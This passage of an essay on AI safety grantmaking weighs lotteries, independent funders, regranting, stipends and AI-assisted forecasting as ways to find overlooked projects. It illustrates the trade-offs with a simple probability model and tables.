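Every grant in the simulation is the same size, but some AI safety grants are very large. A lottery would be a poor way to award Coefficient Giving's $160 million for Resolution, because the funder would get only one try. If one in 50 unfamiliar projects is a breakthrough, a single $10 million grant has a 2% chance of finding one. A hundred grants of $100,000 have an 87% chance of finding at least one, provided that $100,000 is enough to show whether an idea works. Lightcone Commons thinks that many of the most effective grants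 are small, so a lottery could still reach useful projects.

**Differences in ability.** All researchers in the simulation are equally able. In practice, a funder may be able to recognise a capable person even when it can't judge their idea. The GTR AI Safety Fund says it funds people rather than set projects, and Project Tailwind starts by looking for founders. A lottery would ignore what these funders know about applicants, though their judgements could also reflect a bias towards people who resemble past grantees.

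**Opportunists.** A lottery could attract people with poor projects. Manifund reports that reviewers screened out 143 of the 581 applications in grantmaking.ai's 2026 round. If the programme had drawn its 33 winners at random from the other 438, each applicant in the draw would have had a 7.5% chance of about $30,000, an expected value of nearly $2,300. Many AI safety funders' first applications take less than an hour, and people can now use AI to produce a plausible proposal in minutes. After one such lottery, the next round would probably attract many more applicants.

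### Does one funder's blind spot become the field's?

A researcher turned down by one public agency can often apply to another. AI safety researchers have fewer alternatives if Coefficient Giving's staff undervalue their work, since that funder provides over half of the money in Manifund's table.

An adviser to wealthy donors argued in 2026 that two funders the size of Coefficient Giving would be better than one twice as big, for these reasons:

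- Many organisations would have nobody to replace their main funder if it left. Some already ask in strategy meetings what Coefficient Giving will think of a plan.
- People in separate organisations are more likely to notice one another's mistakes than people in the same office.
- A scandal or a financial loss at one funder would do less damage. In 2022 the Future Fund, a large donor to AI safety, collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders paid for it.
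- A funder that assesses $100 million grants is seldom well suited to assessing $100,000 ones.

The adviser also runs a fund that might gain from this advice, but acknowledges its drawbacks. A new funder would make worse decisions at first, and two funders might accidentally fund the same work. They would also compete for staff, and Hazell estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. If the second funder hired from this group, it could end up with the same opinions as the first.

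A second donor could help even if it agreed with the main donor about which projects are good. Coefficient Giving has said that it can usually point outside donors to projects it considers two to five times as cost-effective as its main donor's marginal AI safety grants. The main donor must therefore be leaving some good projects unfunded for reasons other than their merit. A second donor could fund these projects on the advice of the same staff, but it would not find the projects that those staff overlook.

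### When do two opinions help?

Suppose that a funder turns down a good but unfamiliar project 70% of the time and approves a harmful one 5% of the time. A project goes ahead if at least one funder approves it. Let *m* be the chance that a single funder says no, and *s* the share of cases in which two funders follow the same advice and so give the same answer. In the other cases they decide independently. The chance that at least one of them approves is:

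1 − [*sm* + (1 − *s*)*m*²]

| Who decides | Good unfamiliar project goes ahead | Harmful project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 30% | 5% |
| Two funders who always follow the same advice | 30% | 5% |
| Two who follow the same advice half the time | 41% | 7% |
| Two who always decide independently | 51% | 10% |
| Ten who always decide independently | 97% | 40% |
| One funder, with a 30% draw for everything it rejects | 51% | 34% |

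Two independent funders find as many good projects as one funder with a lottery, and they approve less than a third as many harmful ones. This is because a second person evaluates the project, while a lottery treats all rejected projects alike. Independent judgement can therefore give a field variety without a lottery. The benefit disappears if both funders rely on the same adviser.

Adding more funders also helps only up to a point, because a harmful project needs approval from just one of them. With ten funders, at least one approves it 40% of the time. The example assumes that the funders have enough money for everything they approve and that a single funder can pay for a whole project.

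The real funders don't seem fully independent. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* mentions dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give, that take advice from Coefficient Giving. People also move between funders or work for several. For instance, Hazell left Coefficient Giving for Astralis, and the head of the Transformative AI Fund is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. Donors who use Lightcone Commons can read almost all of its evaluations before they commit money.

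Funders also disagree about what to fund. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* describes one grantmaker's decision to focus narrowly on delaying or preventing superintelligent AI that does not share human goals. Macroscopic also funds work on AI misuse and the welfare of AI systems. A project that seems irrelevant to one funder might appeal to the other.

Funders could share facts and warnings about harm, which would help them avoid the worst grants, and still stay independent by deciding separately which projects are promising. A lottery would then be most useful for projects that no funder would choose, because adding more funders with similar opinions would still leave those projects unfunded.

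### What are grantmakers unsure about now?

Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, begins *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) by asking how likely an AI crash is, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading companies lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter, who would have guessed higher, reported that Claude put the chance at 10%. Chen wrote the list of questions for a strategy summit in October and published it in late November with comments from about five people.

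Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, like the donors who work at the AI companies, depend heavily on AI investments. Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. Anthropic has listed its shares since the summit, so its employees' wealth now depends on a public share price.

One commenter suggested that the loss might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be worth less if AI had stalled. In the models' terms, a crash would reduce the number of grants but lengthen the horizon, so funders would have more time to learn from exploration but less money to spend on it. That is a reason to keep some money outside AI shares and to learn now which small projects are worth returning to.

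Others worry about how freely funders will grant the new money. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Nathan Young (2026) senses a return to the "freewheeling regranting" of 2022, when the Future Fund gave many individuals money to grant. Young, an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, asked readers to name the most harmful grants of that period. A systematic answer would be valuable because the risk of harm is one of the main objections to both regranting and lotteries.

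### Which option fits which condition?

A funder that wants more exploration has at least four options, and each depends on something different.

| Option | What has to be true | Does it seem true in AI safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Regranting | Individuals know of different projects and decide separately | Partly, since many know the same people |
| Baseline stipends | Good researchers would otherwise leave, and small sums buy useful work | Unknown |
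| Better-informed review | Somebody has the missing knowledge, and staff have time to collect it | Sometimes, but staff are scarce |
| Small draw among unfamiliar proposals | Enough harmless proposals arrive that nobody can rank, and funders have time to build on successes | Unknown |

Regranting comes closest to the case of independent funders. One early Manifund regrant went to Timaeus, a small research group whose director later co-founded Resolution. This shows that a regrantor can spot people before the largest funder commits to them, but it is one success chosen in hindsight. Manifund's 331 regrants went to 201 projects, so 39% of the regrants went to a project that had already received one. Some of these will have been sensible renewals or joint grants. But a funder that wants variety should check how much its regrantors' choices overlap and choose regrantors who do not all know one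 another.

Sakamoto's model leaves out a practical problem with baseline stipends. Unlike a university system, AI safety has no list of its researchers, so the funder would first have to decide who counts. Money is not the main obstacle, since paying 500 people $80,000 a year would cost $40 million, about 2% of the giving in Manifund's table. Young researchers would also need mentors, useful feedback and access to leading AI models, which a stipend does not provide. Stipends make more sense for people who have already shown that they can work alone and whose topic has gone out of fashion.

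Better-informed review is the natural choice if somebody has knowledge that a funder lacks. FutureSearch uses AI to forecast what AI safety projects would achieve with different amounts of money. It forecast that the nonprofit AI Digest would survive in every case because it had other donors. It also noticed that a proposal from Timaeus was out of date, since the group no longer needed money as a separate organisation. Facts like these are easy to collect and useful to a funder, but a lottery would not use them.

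Forecasts are less helpful with the harder question of whether a project makes AI safer. They need an outcome that somebody can check, and even for AI Digest the main uncertainty was how strictly to judge whether it had met its target. An AI system that learned from the field's past opinions could also share the field's blind spots.

A small draw needs the most unusual conditions, but a funder could test one of them cheaply. For a few months, its staff could mark every proposal they felt unable to judge and ask people outside their usual circle to check those proposals for possible harm. If only a handful passed, there would be too few for a useful draw, and the funder would do better to look for new applicants. If hundreds passed, it could set aside enough money for several dozen small grants, pick the winners at random, and compare them a year or two later with the projects its staff had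 chosen.
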